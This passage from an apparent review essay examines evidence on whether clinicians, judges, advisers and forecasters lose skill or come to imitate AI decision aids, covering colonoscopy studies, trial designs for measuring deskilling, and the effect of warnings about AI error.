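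The fall was also very uneven. It was 12 points at the centre with the highest initial rate and 8 at the next highest, but only about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change was small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the best centres may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without the centre where the rate fell most, the overall rate would have gone from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the fall would no longer be statistically significant in a simple test. Rajiv Bhuta, who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by eight points or more by chance in a dataset that small, though he still called the result "a signal".

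Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This is an objection to the word "deskilling" more than to the finding, since a patient whose adenoma is missed is no better off if the doctor could have found it by looking harder. Budzyń and colleagues give an explanation close to Osmani's. They suppose that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

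They replied to several critics in December 2025, in a response printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the reply, they describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less far across the screen when an AI tool was marking growths. That study supports the idea that people search less while the tool is on, but it doesn't show that they keep searching less when it is off.

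### Studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a single centre in Japan between January 2021 and December 2023. The centre installed an AI tool in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a running total, which shows whether a doctor's results are improving or worsening. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

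The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though it notes that developers of the tool were on the research team. Three years of practice could have improved detection regardless of the tool, so the result shows only that any deskilling was too weak to outweigh other influences. The editorial also mistakenly says that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, but that study had no inexperienced ones.

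In February 2026, two Oxford-funded researchers disputed how good the Japanese results were. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that the group examined without AI had higher rates of high-grade adenomas (4.6% against 3.0%) and of invasive cancer (1.8% against 0.7%). They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small and that lesions of this size, about 2 cm across for the cancers, are hard to miss with or without AI. The team thinks it more likely that the patient groups differed in a way the matching did not capture.

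The counts in the reply support the Japanese team on the adenomas. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, a small difference for groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found. If so, the rate with AI looks low mainly because the tool helped doctors find many more small growths. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. This dispute is about what doctors find while using the tool, so it has little bearing on whether they get worse without it.

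In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up altogether (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because Norway's national registry records this without needing a laboratory result.

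| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range narrowly excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but does not rule out a fall of five percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have depended on it. A measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm would also miss any decline in detecting the small growths that AI tools mostly help with.

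The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The last phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, and learners normally improve in that time. Practice could therefore have hidden a loss, and the trial had no group that learned without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If people search less carefully while a tool is part of their routine and recover once it is gone, both results could be right. The last Norwegian phase also lasted months, so a brief dip at its start would barely show in the average. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in country, tool, patients and measure, any of which could explain the different results.

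Sánchez (2026) appraised nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Only the Polish study measured doctors' unassisted performance after exposure to AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Norwegian trial adds to the doubt about how long it lasts.

### Would imitation lower the detection rate?

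We would expect a lower detection rate from endoscopists who have got used to waiting for the AI tool to mark something, but it is not in itself evidence that they imitate the tool. An endoscopist who had come to imitate it would find the kinds of growth it tends to mark and miss the kinds it tends to miss, even when working without it. Since these tools are good at marking small adenomas, imitating them might well raise the detection rate. The Japanese endoscopists who continued to improve without AI could be an example, though practice would also explain their results.

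The Polish figures offer weak support for the same conclusion. Adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, while advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06. If that pattern is real, the additional growths the doctors missed were mainly less serious ones, many of them small. Doctors who had learned to imitate the tool should have become better at finding these. But the fall in the total could be due to chance, and the doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second.

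Researchers could test for imitation by running the tool afterwards on recordings of colonoscopies that doctors did without it. If the doctors' misses matched the tool's more often over time, that would be evidence of imitation. Serrated lesions would be worth checking. In another letter printed with van de Sande and colleagues', Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that endoscopists who wait for the AI's cues may miss lesions the AI does not detect, and are particularly concerned about serrated ones. Budzyń and colleagues left most serrated lesions out of their detection rate, to match the research that linked the rate to cancer. They agree that the rate might have fallen further if these lesions had been included.

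Van de Sande and colleagues propose that the Polish doctors were reallocating their skills. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That might be a good use of the doctor's time when the tool is on, but when it is off, nobody is watching each frame closely. If so, some other part of the examination should have improved, but the study did not measure those parts.

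The evidence of lasting skill loss is clearer in a profession where the machine did the whole task. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This deskilling did not involve imitation, because the accountants had not been making judgements alongside the system that could drift towards its own.

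The same article reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted engineers had learned less from the task, which is different from losing a skill they already had or copying the assistant's judgement.

### A nurse practitioner who could anticipate the model

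The closest clinical parallel to imitation is a case study of one person. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She examines ultrasound images for signs of an obstruction that may need surgery, and some children then have an invasive nuclear scan. She also oversaw an AI model that predicts the severity of a case from the ultrasound.

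Jethro Kwong and colleagues described what happened next in *When the Model Trains You* (2024). According to SickKids' own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The model was in a silent trial throughout, meaning that researchers ran it on real patients but did not use its output in their care.

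Kwong and colleagues call the change *induced belief revision* and distinguish two sources. People can develop an intuition from collecting and labelling the data for a model, or from repeatedly seeing the model's inputs and outputs. Only the second is imitation of the model. Someone who helps build a model and then watches it run could learn in both ways, and a fall in referrals would look the same in either case.

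If the model did change Rickard's referrals, it caused a shift in unassisted judgement that Noti and Chen could not test for, and did so in an experienced professional. But the evidence for this is thin. No one compared her referrals with those of a colleague who had not seen the model, and a clinician's referral habits can change over three years for many reasons, although the hospital says nothing else about her practice had changed. A stronger test would compare her decisions with the model's child by child, to see whether the children she stopped referring were those the model rated as low risk.

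The hospital presents the change as a benefit, since fewer children had an invasive test. That is probably right if the test would have found no obstruction in the children who avoided it. Even so, the team recommends limiting how much a model can influence clinicians, especially where one person provides most of the critical care. At such a clinic, no colleague is likely to notice if that person also picks up the model's mistakes.

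The case also shows that a silent trial can change the practice it is supposed to leave alone if clinicians see the predictions. *The silent trial* describes an earlier trial, seemingly of a version of the same model, in which a separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinicians did not see them. If a clinician has already come to judge much as the model does, a later comparison of her judgements with and without it would find little difference, and the hospital might conclude that the model had no effect.

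### Scores in court and alerts in college

A similar problem could have affected a trial of pretrial risk scores by Imai and others. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first randomised field experiment on how an algorithmic aid affects human decisions in US criminal justice. The judge saw the algorithm's output in some cases and not in others. If the judge had begun to imitate the algorithm, decisions in the cases without its output would also have moved towards it, and the comparison would have understated its influence.

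Imai and his co-authors found no such carry-over, but their test may have been too weak to detect it, a likely problem for any test within a single judge's caseload. Such a test can compare decisions made soon after the judge has seen many scores with decisions made after seeing few. But if imitation builds up over months, it will affect both sets of decisions about equally. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against imitation.

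Schechtman and colleagues studied college advisers to find out whether people who work with an algorithm still use information that it lacks. Their data come from a trial at Georgia State University, where software rated how much support each student was likely to need. Five specially trained advisers used it with 520 students, while another 517 students had ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's grades averaged 0.16 points higher, and after six years its graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as advising a student to correct a schedule or seek career counselling.

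The researchers adapted a test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency doctors. Among students who looked alike to an algorithm, they checked whether the advisers' choice of intervention was related to how the students later did. It was related for five types of intervention, at the usual 5% threshold. If the researchers had tested all 20 types, chance alone would have produced about one such result. They estimate that advisers plausibly targeted two in three of their interventions using information the algorithm did not have. The advisers' written comments fit this estimate, since they mention students' personal circumstances, money problems and career goals.

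The test is less conclusive here than it was for the emergency doctors. An intervention can change how a student does, so one that helped everybody would be related to later results even if advisers had given it at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind alone cannot show that advisers targeted their help expertly. The comments are therefore important evidence, although advisers wrote them for only some meetings.

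These results suggest that the advisers still had knowledge the software lacked and used it, which is some evidence that the software had not completely taken over their judgement. The results do not show imitation or deskilling, but they do not rule out either. The advisers might have used even more of their own knowledge without the software. The researchers also had no record of the software's past risk ratings, so they could not check whether the advisers' views of students had moved towards those ratings.

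The advisers' job may protect them from imitating the software. The software rated how much support a student needed, while the advisers had to decide what to do about it, so they could not copy its output as their answer. They also met the students and heard things that were not in the records. The court clerk who enters a number for each file has neither protection.

### Forecasters after ChatGPT

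Forecasters produce the same kind of answer as a model, and their errors can be measured once events have happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He first gave 568 questions with known outcomes to three older models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for averaging correlated judgements, combining three such models would remove only about 15% of the error variance, compared with about 53% for three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2.

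If forecasters copied these models, their own errors would become more alike. To test whether forecasters had done so, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, he compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After he accounted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining movement was 2.3% of the distance to the models' answers, which could easily be chance.

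Spiro calculates that his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The confidence interval, −2.7% to 7.3%, is more informative because it rules out larger effects, such as the forecasters as a group moving a tenth of the way to the models' answers. But they moved only about 6% of the way towards the truth over the same period, so an influence of 7% would not have been trivial.

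The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size. The second forecast could have been made as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have had much exposure to it. Spiro compared the forecasts with answers from later models, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The comparison could therefore have missed forecasters who copied the first version of ChatGPT, if its answers differed from those of its successors.

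Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models tended to err. Across five topics, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. With so few topics, and only 60 questions in the later period, the change means little. Models learn from what people write, and Spiro suggests that the early resemblance arose because they picked up biases people already had. Someone who compared forecasters with models only after 2022 could therefore have mistaken errors they already shared for errors the forecasters had copied from the models.

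These forecasters also had little reason to copy the models. On a measure of squared error where lower is better, the Metaculus community scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161. AI forecasters have improved since early 2023. Spiro notes that they got steadily better in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, though they still trailed the best human forecasters there. People have more reason to move towards a better system's answers, so his result is a poor guide to how much forecasters copy now.

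## How can a study tell lost judgement from useful learning?

Most trials of decision aids compare assisted decisions with unassisted ones and treat each case as separate. This means assuming, for example, that seeing a model's score for one defendant does not affect how a clerk judges the next. The assumption is false if people imitate the aid or change how they work in other ways as they get used to it. The trial's estimate of how much the aid helps can then be wrong, and the results may show nothing about how the aid has affected unassisted judgement.

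Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which at least one person used an algorithm more than once. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or persisted after people lost access to it. The count is approximate because an AI research tool first classified the trials, and Wang changed 36 of the classifications when checking them by hand.

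### Four effects of repeated assistance

To describe what such trials miss, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Suppose that after a year, clerks' accuracy depends as follows on whether they have had the model all year and whether they have it for the current case:

| | Without the model now | With the model now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the model before | 70% | 80% |
| Always had the model before | 64% | 76% |

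Let Y(past, now) stand for accuracy, with 1 meaning "with the model" and 0 meaning "without". The effects are then:

- The *global effect*, τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 76 − 70 = +6 points, compares having the model for every case with never having it.
- The *immediate effect*, δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 80 − 70 = +10 points, is the benefit to someone who gets the model for the first time.
- The *habituation effect*, Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 76 − 80 = −4 points, is the difference that long use makes to assisted work.
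- The *skilling effect*, λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 64 − 70 = −6 points, is the difference that long use makes to unassisted work.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, τ = δ + Δ, because the first-time figure of 80% cancels out. The skilling effect is not part of that sum. A trial comparing only permanent users with people who never had the model would find a gain of 6 points, but it would not show that the model helps newcomers more, or that its regular users do worse than their colleagues when the system is down.

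If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative, as here, the benefit shrinks with use. The clerks may have begun to accept the model's errors, or they may have tired of it and begun to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well, because the signs of the effects can't distinguish these explanations. The opposite pattern suggests that people need time to learn to use the model, which a court could shorten by letting clerks practise with it on old files. The total effect is the sum of the two, so an immediate gain of 3 points followed by a habituation effect of −5 would leave people 2 points worse off than if they had never had the model, even though a short trial would have shown a benefit.

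Each of the four effects is a comparison between people at the same time, which matters because other things change during a trial. Suppose the model raised accuracy by 14 points in the first month and the global effect a year later is 6. If the immediate effect has also fallen, from 14 to 10, then 4 of the 8 points lost have nothing to do with exposure and can't be blamed on over-reliance. Clerks without the model may have improved with practice, leaving it less to add.

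### Is a drop after withdrawal a loss of skill?

In the example, clerks who lose the model go from 76% to 64%, a drop of 12 points. Six of those points are deskilling, and the other six are the benefit the model was still providing. In general, the drop equals τ − λ, so it can be large even when λ is zero and nobody has lost any skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between losing a useful tool and having been changed by it.

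A skilling effect can also be negative when nobody has got worse. If all the clerks began the year at 62%, those with the model have improved by 2 points and the others by 8. That still counts as deskilling, but calling it "lost judgement" would be misleading.

The choice of comparison group therefore matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives an invented example in which people later check new claims without AI. They are right 70% of the time if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone, and 60% if they did not practise. Practice with AI taught them something, but no more than practising alone. Wang and Baiocchi's never-assisted group keeps working throughout, so their skilling effect compares practising with AI to practising alone.

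Trattner also recommends waiting, for example one to two weeks, and testing people on items they have not seen before. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people kept some of the gains from an AI assistant after losing access to it, with no evidence of harm. But the follow-up came straight after the task and asked about the same problem, so participants could have been remembering what they had just worked out. The researchers therefore write that the gains "carry over" and avoid calling this learning.

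When researchers test people after longer delays, they have to keep testing the comparison group too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Immediately after an AI corrected the misconception in conversation, people believed it about 37 points less, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. After two months the gap was 21 points. An estimated 62% of that narrowing came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception had weakened by itself, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that nearly half of the correction's effect had worn off.

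### Starting and stopping at different times

No clerk can be in all four cells of the table at once, so a trial needs different people in each. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*. In an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, which many hospitals already know, groups start a treatment at staggered times. The double version adds groups that begin with the treatment and stop at staggered times, along with one group that always has it and one that never does. For 200 clerks and four months, their formula for keeping the worst-case error low gives roughly these groups:

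| Number of clerks | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | off | off | off | off |
| 24 | off | on | on | on |
| 25 | off | off | on | on |
| 29 | off | off | off | on |
| 17 | on | off | off | off |
| 18 | on | on | off | off |
| 21 | on | on | on | off |
| 30 | on | on | on | on |

In month 3, the never-assisted figure comes from the 36 clerks who never get the model and the 29 who have not yet started using it (65 in total). The always-assisted figure comes from the 30 permanent users and the 21 who have not yet stopped. The 25 clerks who start that month show how the model affects first-time users, and the 18 who stop show how regular users manage without it.

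This design is less precise than a simple trial that gives the model to half of the clerks throughout. By month 4, only 66 of the 200 clerks contribute to the estimate of the global effect. The simple trial would use all 200, and its margin of error would be a little over half as wide. The skilling effect in month 4 is estimated by comparing 21 clerks with 36. If each clerk judged 50 cases that month, and clerks' underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be about 3.3 points. A comparison in that month alone would then miss a true loss of 6 points about half the time. Clerks also talk to each other about the model. If that changes how they use it, the trial may have to randomise whole courts, which would leave even fewer independent units.

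The four estimates use each person's data only up to the first month after they switch, so they don't measure whether unassisted accuracy recovers in those who stopped. Data from those people's later months would show this.

A study of skilling alone can be much simpler. Researchers can give one group the model and the other nothing, then test both without it. Vicente and Matute did this in their second experiment, as did Liu and colleagues in their trials with fraction problems. This design uses every participant in the one comparison of interest, but it can show the effect only after a single length of exposure.

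Even in that design, a large number of test results can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In a school experiment by Bastani and others, mathematics classes practised with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4, then sat an exam unaided a few minutes later. The researchers estimated that the ordinary chatbot had lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points of the maximum mark. But the 2,848 results came from only 44 classrooms, and the chatbot had been assigned to whole classrooms. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used methods suited to so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. Their analysis still supported the 13.7-point gain during assisted practice. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of deskilling than its published result suggested.

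### Why does randomising case by case mislead?

In 52 of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, researchers randomised individual cases, so the same person worked with the algorithm on some cases and without it on others. The pretrial study by Imai and others did this with a single judge. This method is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who sees the algorithm for half of their cases may use it differently from someone who always sees it.

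Wang and Baiocchi illustrate the problem with a model of growing automation bias. The probability that a person's decision agrees with the algorithm is

*q* + *uZ* + *vSZ*

where *Z* is 1 if the algorithm's output is visible and 0 if not. *S* measures earlier exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for constant. The person agrees with probability *q* when working alone, *u* is the immediate pull of the output, and *v* is how much that pull can grow.

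Suppose *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.2, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time. People agree with it on 60% of cases when alone, 70% when they first see its output, and 90% after long constant use. In this model they follow good and bad advice equally readily, so each extra point of agreement adds a net 0.6 of a point of accuracy (0.8 gained minus 0.2 lost). Constant advice raises agreement by 30 points in the long run, so it raises accuracy by 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. In a trial that shows the output for a random half of the cases, *S* settles near 0.5 and agreement on assisted cases rises by only 20 points, to 80%. The measured benefit is therefore 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. Running the trial for longer would not help, because exposure would stay at one half.

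If people tire of the algorithm's mistakes, the trial instead overstates what constant advice would achieve, because those who see fewer outputs tire less. Researchers can't correct the estimate afterwards unless they know how people were adapting.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu, addresses the same problem for judges. Its central quantity is *responsiveness*, the probability that a judge who disagrees with an algorithm's recommendation follows it anyway. In one of the paper's models, responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a recommendation. In another, it falls as the number of "high risk" flags grows, because the judge can act on only a limited number. In the third, it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes.

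For the first model, Raji and Liu compare two trials with two identical judges. Suppose a judge's responsiveness is *b* plus *a* times the share of cases with a recommendation, and following the recommendations would raise the share of defendants detained by *ρ* above the judges' default. If each judge sees recommendations for half of their cases, the estimated effect on detention is (*b* + *a*/2)*ρ*. If one judge always sees them and the other never does, it is (*b* + *a*)*ρ*, which is larger by *aρ*/2. With *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.2, the estimated increase in detention is 10 percentage points in the first trial and 14 in the second, though the judges and the algorithm are the same.

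This also explains why the pretrial study's test for carry-over between cases could have missed any response by the judge to the overall amount of exposure to scores. The judge saw scores for the even-numbered cases, so the share of cases with a score soon settled near one half. The test was for effects that depend on the order of cases, and reordering the cases doesn't change that share.

In both papers' models, exposure to predictions doesn't change unassisted judgement. Wang and Baiocchi set the skilling effect to zero for simplicity, and each of Raji and Liu's judges has a default decision that never changes. Raji and Liu mention that a judge might apply patterns from the scored cases to the unscored ones, which would be imitation, but they mainly model other effects. Imitation would increase the trial's error. Suppose that in the earlier example, people who see the output on half their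 cases come to agree with it on 65% of the other half, instead of 60%. Their unassisted accuracy rises from 56% to 59%, and the estimated benefit falls from 12 points to 9, half the true benefit of 18.

Randomising people instead of cases avoids this bias but requires more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case trial only when it had at least about 175 participants for a *v* of 0.2, about 830 for 0.1 and about 3,700 for 0.05. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. For many trials of that size, the case-by-case method would estimate the global effect more accurately despite its bias, but it still could not measure skilling without further assumptions.

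### What accuracy leaves out

Even a trial that does all this properly could find a skilling effect of zero when people have begun to imitate the model, because copying its correct answers might help them as much as copying its errors hurts them. A positive effect is also ambiguous, because people could have learned to judge cases better or merely to imitate an accurate model.

The result also depends on the mix of test cases. In Vicente and colleagues' experiment on medical students, those who had used the model later did slightly better than the other students on the kind of case it had got right and much worse on the kind it had got wrong. At the published error rates, their overall accuracy would be lower than the other students' if more than about one in 14 test cases were of the kind the model got wrong. With fewer such cases, the same students would appear to have benefited from the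 model. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that a shifted boundary between positive and negative samples could explain both results.

A similar doubt applies to a later experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which medical students worked with AI advice and then diagnosed 70 cases alone. One group had also learned after each assisted case whether they and the AI had been right. On 30 cases that depended on a rule nobody had taught them, this group scored 56%, against 48% and 46% for two groups without feedback. They may have discovered the rule, but because the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", they could also have scored better just by giving that answer more often. On the other 40 cases the feedback group did worse, at 74% against 78% and 80%, and overall the three groups were almost level. A test with both positive and negative cases for the hidden rule could have separated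 the two explanations.

Accuracy can also rise while people's errors become more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices who had AI assistance during training were later more accurate, even without it. But assistance during training led to more shared errors than assistance during the diagnostic work that followed. In the second, novices who had AI assistance only for the earlier part of the diagnostic work became more accurate and shared fewer errors once they worked without it, so accuracy can improve without errors becoming more alike.

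Shared errors can be a sign of imitation, but they don't prove it. Novices would also make the same mistakes if they had all drawn the same wrong lesson from the same scans. To show that the novices' errors came from the AI, He and colleagues would have to compare them with the AI's own errors on each scan.

### Comparing people with an output they never saw

A study can make that comparison by running the model on every unassisted case and hiding the result. Wang and Baiocchi use records from such a "silently deployed" tool to sort decisions by whether a person would agree with the model when its output is hidden and when it is shown. In a *yielding* decision the person agrees only when the output is shown, and in an *always aligned* one the person agrees either way. If people came to imitate the model, some yielding decisions would become always aligned. But this change would not show up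 in the two versions of the classification that Wang and Baiocchi analyse, because the decisions with hidden output come from people who have never used the model.

The following check is an inference from these designs, and none of the papers proposes it in this form. Researchers would give the same kinds of cases, without the model's help, to people who have long used the model and people who never have. They would measure how often each group agrees with the model's hidden output, separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. The nearest precedent is Vicente and Matute's measure of acquired bias, which counted unassisted errors on the one type of sample that their model had mislabelled.

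For yes-or-no decisions, the check divides the skilling effect into two parts. If the model is right in a share *m* of cases, then

λ = *m* × *R* − (1 − *m*) × *W*

where *R* is the difference in agreement between the two groups when the model is right, and *W* is the difference when it is wrong. Here are some invented results for a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Unassisted clerks | Agree when the model is right | Agree when the model is wrong | Accuracy |
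|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the model | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Former users who lost skill or make less effort | 68% | 52% | 64% |
| Former users who learned to judge better | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Former users who imitate, with no net change | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Former users who imitate and gain overall | 90% | 60% | 80% |

People who have lost skill or make less effort guess more, so they agree less with the model's correct answers and slightly more with its errors. People who have learned to judge better agree with the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. People who imitate the model agree with it more in both cases. The imitators are the most accurate group in the table, but they catch fewer of the model's errors than clerks who never had the model, so they have lost some of their unique human knowledge.

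Agreement compares answers to the same case, unlike the KL divergence that Noti and Chen used. But more agreement with a model's errors isn't always a sign of copying, because some cases mislead any competent judge. A clerk who learns from experience that earlier missed hearings matter may start to make some of the same mistakes as a model that relies on them, without having learned anything from the model. Vicente and Matute avoided this problem by giving their model an arbitrary error that people rarely made on their own.

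With an ordinary model, researchers could add a second model of similar accuracy that no participant has seen, and look at cases where the two disagree. If former users make the same errors as the familiar model more often than people who never used it, but make the unfamiliar model's errors no more often, copying is the more likely explanation.

The check needs many cases, because researchers can tell learning from imitation only where the model is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement with wrong outputs from 50% to 60%, a study would need about 385 such cases in each group, even if every judgement were independent. That means about 1,900 unassisted judgements per group if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 7,700 if it is right 95% of the time. More accurate models therefore require larger studies, unless researchers deliberately choose cases that the model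 gets wrong.

Researchers also have to know the correct answers. In endoscopy, a growth that both the doctor and the tool missed would go unrecorded. In pretrial work, researchers have outcomes only for defendants judges released. Clerks could judge old files of released defendants in a training session without affecting anyone, but researchers could then miss errors about the kind of defendant judges usually detain.

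## What helps people keep an independent judgement?

Most experiments on over-reliance test whether people follow wrong advice while they can see it. A remedy that works in these experiments may have no effect on the judgements people make before the advice appears or after it is gone. The evidence on warnings is more useful, because Vicente and Matute tested their effect on the bias people acquire from an algorithm.

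### Warning people that the model makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their tissue-sample task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified 60 samples with a simulated AI and then 25 without it. The AI again mislabelled only one kind of sample with a 60/40 split.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. The second experiment, with 198 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third, with 243 participants, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

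| Errors on the samples the AI mislabelled | With the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
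| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups made fewer errors in every comparison, but few of the individual differences are conclusive. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted samples. In the third experiment, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI's error, and the later difference, 15% against 24%, was not significant.

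Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people's later judgements, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. This argument is weak because the warned group's error rate was 15%, well above the other group's 6%, and the gap fell short of significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The evidence is better when the three experiments are pooled. Weighted by precision, they show that the general warning or the "20% wrong" message reduced unassisted errors by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 17). Judging by the third experiment, which had an unassisted group for comparison, a warning removes about half of the acquired bias.

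Oddly, warned people in that experiment went along with the AI almost as often as the others but then made its error less often. They may have accepted labels they did not believe, which would have left them less to unlearn. Vicente and Matute note that people sometimes follow advice they disagree with to avoid blame for contradicting it. But in the first two experiments, the warnings made no significant difference to how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Warned people may have been more careful with samples they could get right, but still have shifted where they drew the line between categories.

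A warning is easy to display, but it can make people distrust a good model. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and others in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. Vicente and Matute's own experiments could hardly have detected this effect, because the task was so easy that people could ignore the AI and still classify nearly every sample correctly. When a model is more accurate than its users, the same caution would lead them to reject correct answers.

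Warnings also failed in a 2023 study by Vered and others, in which participants followed an AI's wrong recommendations even though they had read that its advice was not always correct. Vicente and Matute ran each of their tests in a single session, so nobody knows whether the court clerk would still heed a warning after a year of mostly good scores.

### Judging before seeing the output

Writing down an initial judgement gives people something to compare the algorithm's output with. The order in which they receive information also seems to matter. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that used numerical anchors (numbers that pull people's estimates towards them) instead of AI advice. When people saw the anchor before the background information, their estimates were on average about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value. When they saw it after the background information,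 their estimates were 68% of the way.

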